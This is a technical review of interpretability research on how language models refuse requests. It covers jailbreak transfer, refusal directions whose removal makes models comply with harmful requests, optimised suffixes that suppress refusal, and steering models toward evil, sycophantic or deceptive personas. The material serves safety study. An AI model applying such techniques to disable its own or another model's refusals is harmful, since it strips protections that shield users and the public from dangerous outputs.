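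Activations in different models have different dimensions, so the researchers compared neighbourhoods instead of directions. In each model, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, the similarity of the models is

$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

For each pair of models, they then measured transfer, which is how well a jailbreak's average strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose more steadily with similarity.

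Angell and colleagues also trained models to imitate other models' replies to harmless prompts. This made the two models' representations more similar and increased the transfer of jailbreaks between them, so the relationship probably doesn't arise only because some models belong to the same family. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in shared representations. But imitation also changes how a model responds, and the imitating model may pick up the other's tendency to follow certain kinds of instruction along with its representations.

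Different jailbreaks could use different representations within a model even if models share those representations with each other. For example, role play could exploit one weakness that Llama and Qwen have in common, and encoding another. The main analysis pools all 33 strategies, so it cannot distinguish this from a single common weakness. Measuring transfer separately for each family of jailbreaks would help, because if all jailbreaks depended on one representation, pairs of models that share a vulnerability to role play should also tend to share vulnerabilities to encoding and optimised suffixes.

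## Different refusal directions and the components they act through

If several jailbreaks disable the same refusal mechanism, that mechanism could be as simple as one direction in the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues tested whether a single direction controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and selected one of the resulting vectors. When they projected this vector out of the activations at every layer and token, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had refused before. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests; Gemma 7B, for example, replied that yoga could be dangerous when asked for three of its benefits.

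The researchers conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. This shows that one such direction exists, but there may be others. If refusal takes several steps, each step could have its own direction, and blocking any one step would stop the refusal. The direction also comes only from harmful requests, whereas models refuse for other reasons, such as missing information.

Even for harmful requests, the effect of removing the direction depends on the prompt. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when given its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Adding the default system prompt reduced compliance from 62.9% to 4.4% in Llama 2 70B, but hardly changed it in Qwen 7B. So a system prompt can apparently make some models refuse through a mechanism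 that doesn't depend on the direction. Further tests suggest that the content of the guidelines is only part of the reason.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some are refusals of unsafe requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crime. Others are refusals of requests that are incomplete, have no determinable answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. For each kind, the researchers took the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

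In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Noise explains little of the difference between kinds, because directions from repeated samples of the same kind had cosines of at least 0.95 with each other. Some of those samples shared prompts because the pools were small (the hate-speech pool held only about 50), but correcting for this lowers the hate-speech cosine only from 0.99 to about 0.97 at worst.

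The similarity between kinds is harder to interpret because ten of the 11 directions subtract a baseline drawn from the same pool of benign prompts, and a shared baseline alone can produce cosines of about 0.5. Among those ten, the average cosine is 0.77 between two safety directions, 0.64 between two non-safety directions, and 0.47 between a safety and a non-safety direction. The shared baseline could therefore account for all the similarity between safety and non-safety refusals, but probably not for all the similarity within each group.

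The eleventh direction allows a rough check because it comes from XSTest, a benchmark with its own benign prompts. Its cosines with nine of the others average 0.35, while the main safety direction, which uses the shared pool, averages 0.47 with the same nine. The shared prompts may account for the 0.12 gap, but the two directions also come from different harmful prompts. Separate benign prompts don't entirely remove the problem, because both sets consist of requests the model can simply answer.

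### One trade-off or several

The researchers next added each direction while the models answered 100 prompts that call for refusal and 100 benign ones. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 98% of the prompts that call for refusal and 88% of the benign ones. The researchers conclude that all the directions act as one control, which raises refusal and over-refusal together.

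Results at such high strengths can't distinguish the directions, because any vector that makes a model refuse everything scores the same. Lower strengths are more informative. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, first for prompts that call for refusal and then for benign ones.

| Direction from | Gemma, strength 30 | Gemma, strength 60 | Llama, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 46 / 30 |
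| Requests that treat the model as a person | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 55 / 31 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 52 / 31 |
| Main safety set | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 58 / 31 |
| Help with crime | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 31 |
| Inappropriate topics | 99 / 60 | 100 / 99 | 60 / 30 |

In Gemma, the directions seem to produce roughly the same combinations of refusal rates, but at different strengths. With the crime direction at strength 30, Gemma refused 66% of benign prompts and 98% of prompts that call for refusal. With the treat-as-a-person direction at strength 60, it refused 66% and 100%. But Gemma refused nearly all the prompts that call for refusal at every strength, so there was little room for the directions to differ.

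Llama's refusal rates had more room to rise, and the trade-off differed between directions. Without steering, Llama refused 44% of the prompts that call for refusal and 26% of the benign ones. Both directions raised refusals of benign prompts by 4 points, but the direction from inappropriate topics raised refusals of the prompts that call for them by 16 points, compared with 2 for the direction from incomplete requests. This 14-point difference is about two standard errors, so it needs replication. It may mean that safety directions add refusals more selectively when the test prompts are mostly about safety.

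The directions differ most clearly in the reasons the steered models give for refusing. In Gemma, the treat-as-a-person direction made the model cite its own limitations in all 25 test replies, even though the requests were harmful. The main safety direction made it cite harm or ethics in all 25. The reasons matched the directions less closely in Llama, where safety was the most common reason under the treat-as-a-person direction.

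Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured a similar effect on wording. They asked Gemma 2 9B about its hidden instructions, questions it already refuses, while adding a direction built from harmful requests. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of safety terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size gave at most 2.16. The word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise is a shift towards formulaic refusals.

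The 11 directions could reflect the topics of the prompts instead of the reasons for refusing. To test this, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of replies citing those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Among the other five rewritings, the largest rise was from 26 to 33, and two produced no rise. The reason for refusing therefore affects the direction at least sometimes.

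### What remains after removal

With a single safety direction projected out, Gemma still refused at most 15% of the safety-related prompts it had refused before, compared with 34% to 45% of those in the four non-safety categories. Llama and Qwen still refused 28% to 49% of the prompts in most non-safety categories, but only 11% and 15% of the incomplete requests. Non-safety refusals evidently use something beyond the safety direction. They also depend on something the safety direction contains, since removing it eliminated more than half of them in Gemma.

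A second ablation test complicates this. The researchers removed each of the 11 directions from Gemma in turn and tested the model on a pool of prompts of all kinds. Ablating the direction derived from requests for help with crime removed 14% of refusals, and no other direction removed more than 4%. The researchers interpret this as poor transfer between kinds of refusal, but most of the safety directions removed only 0% to 3% of refusals even on safety prompts, so the failure isn't specific to transfer. A direction derived from a different selection of prompts in the same safety dataset removed 76% of all refusals, so the choice of examples within a category evidently mattered more than the category itself.

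Adding any of these 11 directions produces refusals, but in Gemma they are mostly not necessary for refusal. Researchers comparing elicitation methods could mistake a direction that can produce a behaviour for one that the behaviour depends on. If removing a role-prompt direction leaves sycophancy under pressure intact, they should check that removing it stops sycophancy under role prompts before concluding that the two have different bases.

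The researchers report that directions built from a mixture of all 11 kinds worked better, and they take this as evidence of a common core. Their main table lists a mixed direction that removed 87% of refusals in Qwen. But in the detailed results, that figure is for a direction built from safety prompts alone, and three ways of mixing the kinds removed an average of 27% to 51% of refusals. Mixing did help in Gemma, where the averages were 43% to 79%.

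### Shared and specialised features

To look for the common core, the researchers used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. For each feature $j$ and each kind of refusal, they computed

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

where $f_j$ is the share of prompts on which the feature is active just before the reply. They then listed the 1,000 features with the highest scores for each kind.

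At layer 20 of Gemma, they report that all 11 lists share 893 features. This can't be right, because two of the lists share only 767, which is therefore the most that all 11 could share. Even 767 may overstate the shared core. Khindkar and Povarova, who also used an autoencoder at this layer, report an average of about 91 active features per token. Lists of 1,000 may therefore include many features that seldom or never fire at the position in question. These features would have nearly equal scores, so sorting could put the same ones in every list.

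Shorter lists of top-ranked features give better evidence that settings share features. Among the ten highest-ranked features in each setting, the researchers identify seven that activate consistently across settings. These respond to requests for harmful content, impossible knowledge or missing material, among others. More specialised features respond to targeted harassment, requests for drawings, or exact predictions of the future. Adding the average direction of the top ten features also made models refuse more, while random sets of features had much weaker effects.

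The labels of the shared features are less certain. GPT-4 wrote them from the prompts that activated each feature most, and it gave the same feature different labels on different data. It labelled one feature as harmful public communications in the pooled data, but as unsupported formats in the data on requests beyond the model's abilities. Such a feature might respond to something broader, like an instruction to produce content, and have no particular connection with refusal.

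If refusal directions share features, each could be a different mixture of a common core and specialised parts. Adding any of these directions would strengthen the core, which would make the model refuse, while the specialised parts would influence the reason it gives. This fits the steering results, but it describes only the point where the researchers add the vectors. Directions with few features in common could still converge later in the model.

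### Tracing a steering vector through the model

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced what happens after that point. For both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they built three refusal vectors: a difference in means, a vector trained to make example replies likely, and a vector trained to favour desired replies over undesired ones. Within each model, they added all three at the same layer. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

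Their procedure searches for a circuit, which here means a set of connections that carries the vector's effect. Each connection runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to the input of a later one.

1. Generate replies with and without the vector, and keep the prompts on which it changes a refusal into an answer or the reverse.
2. Run the model twice on the same text, once with the vector and once without. At each position where the runs favour different next tokens, measure how far the model prefers the steered token to the unsteered one. Call this difference in logits $m$.
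3. Estimate how much each connection contributes to $m$, and average over positions and replies.
4. Take the highest-scoring connections and discard any that don't lie on a path from the steering layer to the output. Add more until the circuit reaches the intended size.
5. Steer the model again, but hold every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value.

Testing every connection separately in step 3 would take too long, so the researchers estimate the contributions from gradients:

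$$\text{score}(u, v) = (u - u^*)^\top \, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{\text{strength } i\alpha/T}$$

Here $u$ and $u^*$ are the earlier component's output with and without steering, and $v$ is the later component's input. The gradient measures how sensitive the outcome is to that input. Averaging it over $T = 10$ steps of increasing strength makes the estimate more accurate when the model responds nonlinearly.

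Step 5 gives the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the result when steering acts only through the circuit, $m(M)$ the result when it acts through the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the result without steering. If these are 4.5, 6 and −4, the faithfulness is 8.5/10 = 0.85, which is the threshold that the researchers chose. For the difference in means, about 10% of the 8,790 connections from the steering layer onwards were enough in Gemma, and 11% of 124,441 in Llama. The remaining connections had almost no effect without the circuit.

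### How much the circuits overlap

Cheng and colleagues define the overlap of two circuits as

$$\frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{\min(|C_1|, |C_2|)}$$

About 90% of the connections in the smaller circuit of each pair were also in the larger one, whichever methods had produced the vectors. This measure can overstate the similarity of circuits of different sizes. If a circuit of 300 connections lies entirely inside one of 1,200, their overlap is 1, although three quarters of the larger circuit is missing from the smaller. But circuits of the same size also overlapped strongly. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.9 share 82% of the connections found in either. Random circuits of the same sizes would overlap far less, because even the largest circuits in the comparison contained only about 14% of the connections.

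The researchers also steered with each vector through the circuits they had found for the other two. Most of the effect survived in every combination. Random circuits twice the size carried less than 10% of it.

Vectors with cosines as low as 0.10 can therefore act through largely the same later connections. This is the clearest evidence so far that different directions can share downstream components, but the experiment's design may explain some of the overlap. The researchers trained the two optimised vectors partly on replies generated with the difference-in-means vector, so all three steer towards similar text. The random circuits are also an easy comparison, because randomly chosen connections seldom form complete, important paths. A harder control would be the circuit for another behaviour, such as sycophancy, steered from the same layer. If that circuit also overlapped by 90%, the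 shared connections might just be the usual route from that layer to the output.

Vectors that act through the same connection can also send different information along it. Cheng and colleagues computed each attention head's direct response to each vector and identified the words that response makes more likely. One head in Gemma produced words like "forbidden" for all three vectors. A later head produced harm-related words for the difference in means and the preference-trained vector, but not for the third.

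The vectors can have similar effects despite low cosines, perhaps partly because much of what lowers the cosine is in coordinates with little influence on refusal. About 85% of the coordinates in Gemma's vectors, and 96% in Llama's, could be set to zero with little loss. The coordinates that mattered coincided between methods more often than expected by chance.

### Directions that leave each other unchanged

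Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that refusal has several independent mechanisms. They used optimisation to search for directions that increased refusal when added, reduced refusal of harmful requests when removed, and left replies to harmless requests unchanged.

They first found whole regions of directions that affect refusal. In a two-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges $b_1$ and $b_2$, every mixture $\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2$ with non-negative weights affects refusal. All the tested models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families had cones of up to five dimensions, though the weakest directions became less effective as the cone's dimension grew. Two refusal directions can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0 even though every direction between them also affects refusal.

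Two directions with a cosine of 0 aren't necessarily independent. Removing one doesn't immediately change the activation's component along the other, but a later layer may read the first direction and write along the second. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

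They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ considered,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda), \qquad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ the activation when $\mu$ has been projected out throughout the model. In practice, the researchers penalised differences between the two sides at the last token of harmful prompts, so the independence they achieved is approximate and limited to that position.

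Several directions met this criterion and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each new one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful compliance, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. A prompt suffix optimised to obtain compliance and suppress the first independent direction succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. This shows that a prompt can suppress the direction, but it doesn't establish that ordinary jailbreaks do so.

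Independent refusal directions can act through the same component, so their independence does not establish Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion that distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Suppose an attention head adds the activation's extents along $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and triggers refusal when the total exceeds 1. Removing either direction stops the refusal of a request with extents of 0.8 and 0.8, but if the extents are 1.2 and 1.2, both directions must be removed. Removing both therefore stops more refusals than removing either one, although a single head triggers them all. If the head writes its output along a third direction, removing $\lambda$ need not change the extent along $\mu$ at any layer, so the two can be representationally independent.

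The two studies are compatible because representational independence concerns whether removing one direction changes another, while circuit overlap concerns which connections carry the directions' effects. Tracing circuits for the independent directions would show whether those circuits overlap. It would be best to find the directions with more varied targets first, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised them all towards the same replies, which they too had generated with the difference-in-means direction.

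### Added vectors and ordinary refusals

A steering circuit may differ from the circuit a model uses when it refuses without steering. Cheng and colleagues added their vectors at one layer of each model and considered only connections from that layer onwards. Ordinary refusal starts earlier, because the model has to detect what is wrong with the request and move that information to the position where the reply begins. Adding a vector at every token bypasses these steps.

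The way steering used attention suggests that the difference could be large. Attention determines both which earlier tokens a head reads and what it copies from them. When the researchers kept the heads reading the same tokens as they did without steering, steering lost only 9% of its effect on average across three models. When they held the copied content fixed instead, it lost 64%. Steering with a vector at every token can work without redirecting attention much, but a jailbreak may well work by redirecting it. Arditi and colleagues found that optimised suffixes interfere with how the refusal direction spreads between token positions, and an added vector makes that spread unnecessary. Two jailbreaks could therefore differ in how they change which tokens the heads read, which a steering circuit leaves out.

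Khindkar and Povarova tested refusals without an added vector. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they found a cosine of 0.25 between the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for refusing questions about the model's own instructions and configuration. They used the same ordinary questions as a baseline for both directions, which could explain the small similarity. They ruled out the baseline as the source of the difference by separating the two kinds of refusal directly.

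They then switched off the 250 autoencoder features most associated with each kind of refusal. Switching off the harmful-request features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of self-reference questions at 100%. Switching off the self-reference features reduced refusals of self-reference questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. These percentages come from matching typical refusal phrases, and by that measure the result looks like a double dissociation. But when a judge scored actual compliance from 0 to 5, scores rose by 0.85 for harmful requests and by only 0.20 for self-reference questions, where the interval included zero. The model mostly replaced outright refusals of self-reference questions with evasive answers.

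The researchers considered two explanations: separate circuits throughout, or separate detectors that feed a shared final stage. They favour separate circuits because the two sets of features matter at different depths. Switching off the self-reference features affected compliance most at layer 9, where switching off the harmful-request features had almost no effect. But detectors that feed a shared stage could also work at different depths. At layer 31, switching off the harmful-request features raised compliance by 0.75 for harmful requests and by 0.65 for self-reference questions. At layer 20, it raised compliance for self-reference questions by only 0.05. The features at layer 31 respond to apologies and safety warnings, so they may belong to a stage that produces both kinds of refusal. However, the 0.65 estimate is based on only 20 prompts and has an interval of 0.05 to 1.35, so the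 evidence for a shared final stage in ordinary refusals is suggestive at best.

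## Prompting compared with steering

A vector added to a model's activations might put the model into a state that some prompt could also produce, or it might lead to similar text through a state unlike any that a prompt could produce. In that case, steering experiments would reveal little about how prompts elicit the same behaviour.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt exactly. A model has a finite vocabulary and context window, so it has finitely many possible prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so a steered state would match a prompt only if the steering vector moved one activation exactly onto another.

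Researchers compute steering vectors from these same activations, so the proof has to rule out an accidental alignment:

1. Take the steered prompt and any candidate prompt, and define
$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'_k(\Theta) - (r_i(\Theta) + v(\Theta)) \rVert^2$$
where $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $r'_k$ is the candidate's activation at position $k$, $r_i$ is the activation at position $i$ of the steered run before the vector is added there, and $v$ is the steering vector. The two states match only if $g$ is zero.
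2. If the MLPs use a smooth function such as GELU, the activations are analytic in the parameters, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series. A difference in means is a sum of activations, so $v$ and $g$ are analytic too.
3. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. It is therefore enough to construct one setting of the parameters, however artificial, for which $g$ is not zero.
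4. A model that starts from random parameters and trains for a finite number of steps then has zero probability of a match for this pair of prompts. Because there are only finitely many pairs, the probability that any of them match is also zero.

The proof assumes that the examples behind the vector vary in length and wording, which they do in practice. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers. The result still holds for a vector designed to force a match at one token, because the two runs almost surely differ at the next token.

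Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that reproduce steered activations in Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered the models by subtracting a refusal vector or adding an "evil" persona vector, using ten prompts for each. Their search algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match for even the first token in any model.

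That failure was almost inevitable, because at the first position the model has processed only one token and so has only as many possible states as the vocabulary has entries. A role or an earlier conversation affects the tokens that come after it, but the search could not find prompts that add one because it was limited to prompts of the same length as the original.

In a second test, the researchers used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant replies before each request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. The researchers also told Llama to copy a steered reply word for word. It did, but its activations over the reply still differed from the steered ones, so identical text does not imply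 identical internal states.

### What exact unreachability leaves open

The proof extends an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Two paraphrases of one jailbreak will therefore almost surely produce different activations, just as a prompt and a steering vector do. To compare elicitation methods, we need to know how far apart the activations are and in which directions they differ.

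Two activation states can be far apart overall even if they match on the dimension that controls a behaviour. Suppose the first of two activation dimensions controls refusal and the second tracks the length of the conversation. A model that refuses is at (3, 0). Steering moves it to (0, 0), and sixty-four examples in the prompt move it to (0, 10). The examples leave the model more than three times as far from the steered state as it was originally, but they change refusal by the same amount as steering does. This could explain the Llama results, and projecting the activations onto the refusal direction would help to test that.

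Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the near matches, where a steered state lies just outside the set that prompts can reach. These cases matter because the model may process such a state normally but not a more distant one. Braun suggests that steered text may become incoherent because steering pushes activations outside their normal region, giving later layers inputs that did not occur in training. If so, researchers could still learn how a prompt works from a small push, but a large one might show them only how the model breaks down.

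Unreachable states may also produce behaviour that is hard to obtain with a prompt. One version of Llama 3 8B was trained to stay safe when its activations were perturbed. It complied with none of 572 harmful requests under a simple prompt attack, but with 91% of them under steering. This shows that compliance was harder to obtain with a prompt, but not that it required steering, since other prompts might have succeeded.

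### How much of a prompt's effect is a shift

If prompts mostly shifted activations by a constant vector, steering would be a good model of prompting even if the two didn't match exactly. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested this in three language models and three models that also take images. They presented the same texts or images with two different questions. For example, they paired 1,920 short stories with either "What topic is this text about?" or "What emotion does this text express?"

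They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and looked for one map that would turn the activations for the first question into those for the second. They tried five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before:

- a shift, which adds the same vector to every activation
- a shift with a rotation or reflection and uniform scaling
- the same, but with a separate scale for each rotated axis
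- an affine map, which combines a shift with any linear mixing of dimensions
- a nonlinear map, here a small neural network

The best shift is the difference between the two average activations, so the first map amounts to constant steering with a difference in means. The researchers scored each map on held-out texts or images by the share of the change it explained:

$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_s \lVert x_s^B - f_k(x_s^A) \rVert^2}{\sum_s \lVert x_s^B - x_s^A \rVert^2}$$

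where $x_s^A$ and $x_s^B$ are the activations for item $s$ under the two questions and $f_k$ is the map.

The shift explained the largest share, especially in early layers. The affine map's extra flexibility added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Separate scales and nonlinearity added little. The richer maps mattered more in middle and late layers.

A shift can explain most of the change in activations and still miss the part the answer depends on. Suppose a joyful and a sad story have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) under the topic question, and (5, 2) and (5, −2) under the emotion question. The best shift is (5, 0), which explains 83% of the change. But it leaves the stories separated along the first dimension, whereas the emotion question separates them along the second. Rotating the topic activations by 90 degrees and doubling them before applying the shift explains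 the rest.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested for this by replacing the activation at one layer with its mapped version and running the model from there. The shift alone changed many answers, and each richer map brought the answers closer to those the model gives to the second question. Only the affine and nonlinear maps came close to restoring the way the items are grouped under the second question.

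The researchers asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images, for the capital of France while showing it a photograph, then mapped its activation towards the question "How many people are in this image?" In the published examples, the shift stopped the model from answering "Paris", but the model then answered "two" for almost every photograph, so the shift conveyed that the answer should be a number but mostly not which number. With rotation and uniform scaling, the model's answer matched the one produced by the counting question's own activation in five of seven examples.

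The researchers describe the effect of a prompt as a low-complexity transformation. That description fits the shift better than the affine map, which needs a matrix of about 17 million entries in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The shift explained much less in Llama's deeper layers when they fitted the maps on emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles. The prompts they tested ask for different information about an input, whereas sycophancy might need less reorganisation.

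### Prompts act more strongly on some tokens

Cheng and Kriegeskorte examined only the last token of the prompt, but *Steer Like the LLM* measures a prompt's effect throughout the reply. The researchers generated a reply with an instruction to be sycophantic, ran the same reply through the model without the instruction, and took the difference in activations at each token. The instruction had a strong effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less sycophantic, and hardly any effect on many other tokens, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

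The researchers therefore trained a vector whose strength depends on the activation it is added to:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $z$, $w$ and $b$ are trained so that the steered activations match those produced by the prompt. With $\alpha = 1$, the method adds $2.5z$ at the start of a sentence if $w \cdot h + b$ is 2.5 there, and adds nothing in the middle of a phrase if the value there is −1.

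The table gives average scores from 0 to 100 for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. The researchers adjusted the strength of each steering method until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant trained vector | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
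| One layer, token-specific strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant trained vectors | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, token-specific strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token adds 9 to 25 points when the vectors act at a single layer. When they act at every layer, it makes little difference, and in one model it lowers the score. Constant steering may do well in that case because the model itself partly redistributes the effect across tokens. In late layers, the effects of a constant vector began to vary across tokens much as a prompt's effects do.

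The researchers also measured the distance between each method's effect on the activations and the prompt's effect, divided by the size of the prompt's effect. A score of 0 means the steered activations match the prompted ones exactly, and 1 means they are as far from the prompted ones as they would be without steering. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, single-layer steering scored above 1 at the layer where the vector was added, so it made the activations there less like the prompted ones. The score fell below 1 in later layers, perhaps because the vector and the prompt act through the same later components, or because later layers bring unusual activations back towards their normal range.

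Token-specific steering at all layers produced activations much closer to those from prompting. From layer 10 onwards, they were closer to the activations from a sycophancy instruction than were those from an equivalent instruction worded differently. Steering can therefore match a prompt's activations about as closely as a reworded prompt does, though never exactly.

This comparison favours the imitation somewhat, because the researchers trained it on replies to several instructions and it will tend towards their average effect. If each instruction's effect differs from that average by a distance $s$, in a direction unrelated to the others, the effects of two instructions are $\sqrt{2}\,s$ apart, but the average is $s$ from each. This alone could make the imitation up to 29% closer to an instruction's effect than another instruction's effect is. The measurement also uses replies that the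 prompted model wrote, so it doesn't show that the states stay close when the steered model writes its own.

Steering imitated prompting less well for instructions about format, such as answering in a given number of sections. When steering was applied at one layer, with its strength set separately for each token, models followed 55% to 66% of these instructions, depending on the model, if the vectors were trained to raise the probability of the right reply. They followed 22% to 48% if the vectors were trained to match the prompt's activations. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the mismatch with those activations, which suggests that a single direction per layer cannot represent what those prompts do.

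### Adding up examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues set aside the full state and consider one quantity, the model's degree of belief in a concept such as a persona. They measure it in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it does not:

$$\log o = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

$b$ is the starting belief, $m$ is the steering strength, and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The other three parameters set how much steering and examples contribute. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is $1/(1 + e^{-\log o})$.

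The steering term follows from assuming that the log-odds of the concept are linear in the activation $h$. If they equal $w \cdot h + c$, adding $m$ times a direction $d$ to $h$ changes them by $m\,(w \cdot d)$, whatever the prompt. The exponent $1-\alpha$ accounts for earlier findings that each additional example contributes less than the one before.

To see how the two terms combine, take the invented values $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

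| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability | Log-odds with $m = 1$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.998 | 8 | 0.9997 |

The model needs 16 examples to reach even odds without the steering vector and about seven with it. The vector always adds 2 to the log-odds, but this raises the probability of the behaviour by 22 percentage points with four examples, 38 with 16, and almost nothing with 64. Researchers should therefore compare cross-steering results in log-odds.

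Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation separately for each model and each of five personas, such as psychopathy and the belief that life has no meaning. They used yes-or-no questions, up to 128 examples and 29 steering strengths. This gave 725 average probabilities to fit with four parameters. Predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.97 to 0.98 on steering strengths left out of the fit in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, about the same as in Llama 3.1 8B. For traits that Llama 8B already tends to show, the correlation was 0.87. High correlations were easier to achieve because the probabilities ran from near 0 to near 1 and most of the omitted strengths lay between strengths in the fit. In a more specific test, predicting how many examples would make the behaviour more likely than not, the correlations were 0.91 to 0.97.

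The equation fails when steering is strong. Beyond a certain strength, which differed between personas, the probability fell back towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. When more examples were added, the probability levelled off near its maximum instead of falling. This difference fits Braun's suggestion that strong steering takes activations outside their normal region.

Another result weakens the case that the equation describes the activations. In Llama 8B, the researchers built psychopathy vectors from prompts that contained examples. Adding a single example sharply reduced the cosine similarity with the vector from a bare question, and the new vectors steered less well at equal length. The direction here depends on the prompt, although the theory assumes one fixed direction for each concept.

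Mishra and colleagues argue that their proof shows examples and steering are not mechanistically equivalent, because there need not be any series of examples that reproduces the steered activations. This holds for the full activations, but both methods could still change the same quantity within them. A more direct test would ablate the steering direction and check whether examples still raise the log-odds of the behaviour.

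### Traits and identities

A single quantity may be enough for a trait such as agreeableness, but imitating Marie Curie also requires facts about her. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with steering on 50 behaviours. They built a steering vector for each behaviour by taking the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's mean activations at layer 15 on prompts that encouraged the behaviour and on prompts that discouraged it. They then added the vector at the same layer. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

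| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions the model already has but cannot supply knowledge. The counting example suggests one reason. A constant vector contains what the training replies have in common, but each question to Marie Curie requires a different fact. A prompt also leaves the name in the context, where attention heads can use it to look up the relevant fact. A vector added halfway through the model is added after the early layers have run.

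The study cannot show that steering in general has this limit, because it tested only one layer and a constant strength, and *Steer Like the LLM* found that both choices make steering much weaker. The baseline is also in doubt, because the prompted model is Llama 3.1 8B in the methods section but Llama 2 70B in an appendix caption. If the caption is right, part of the gap comes from comparing different models.

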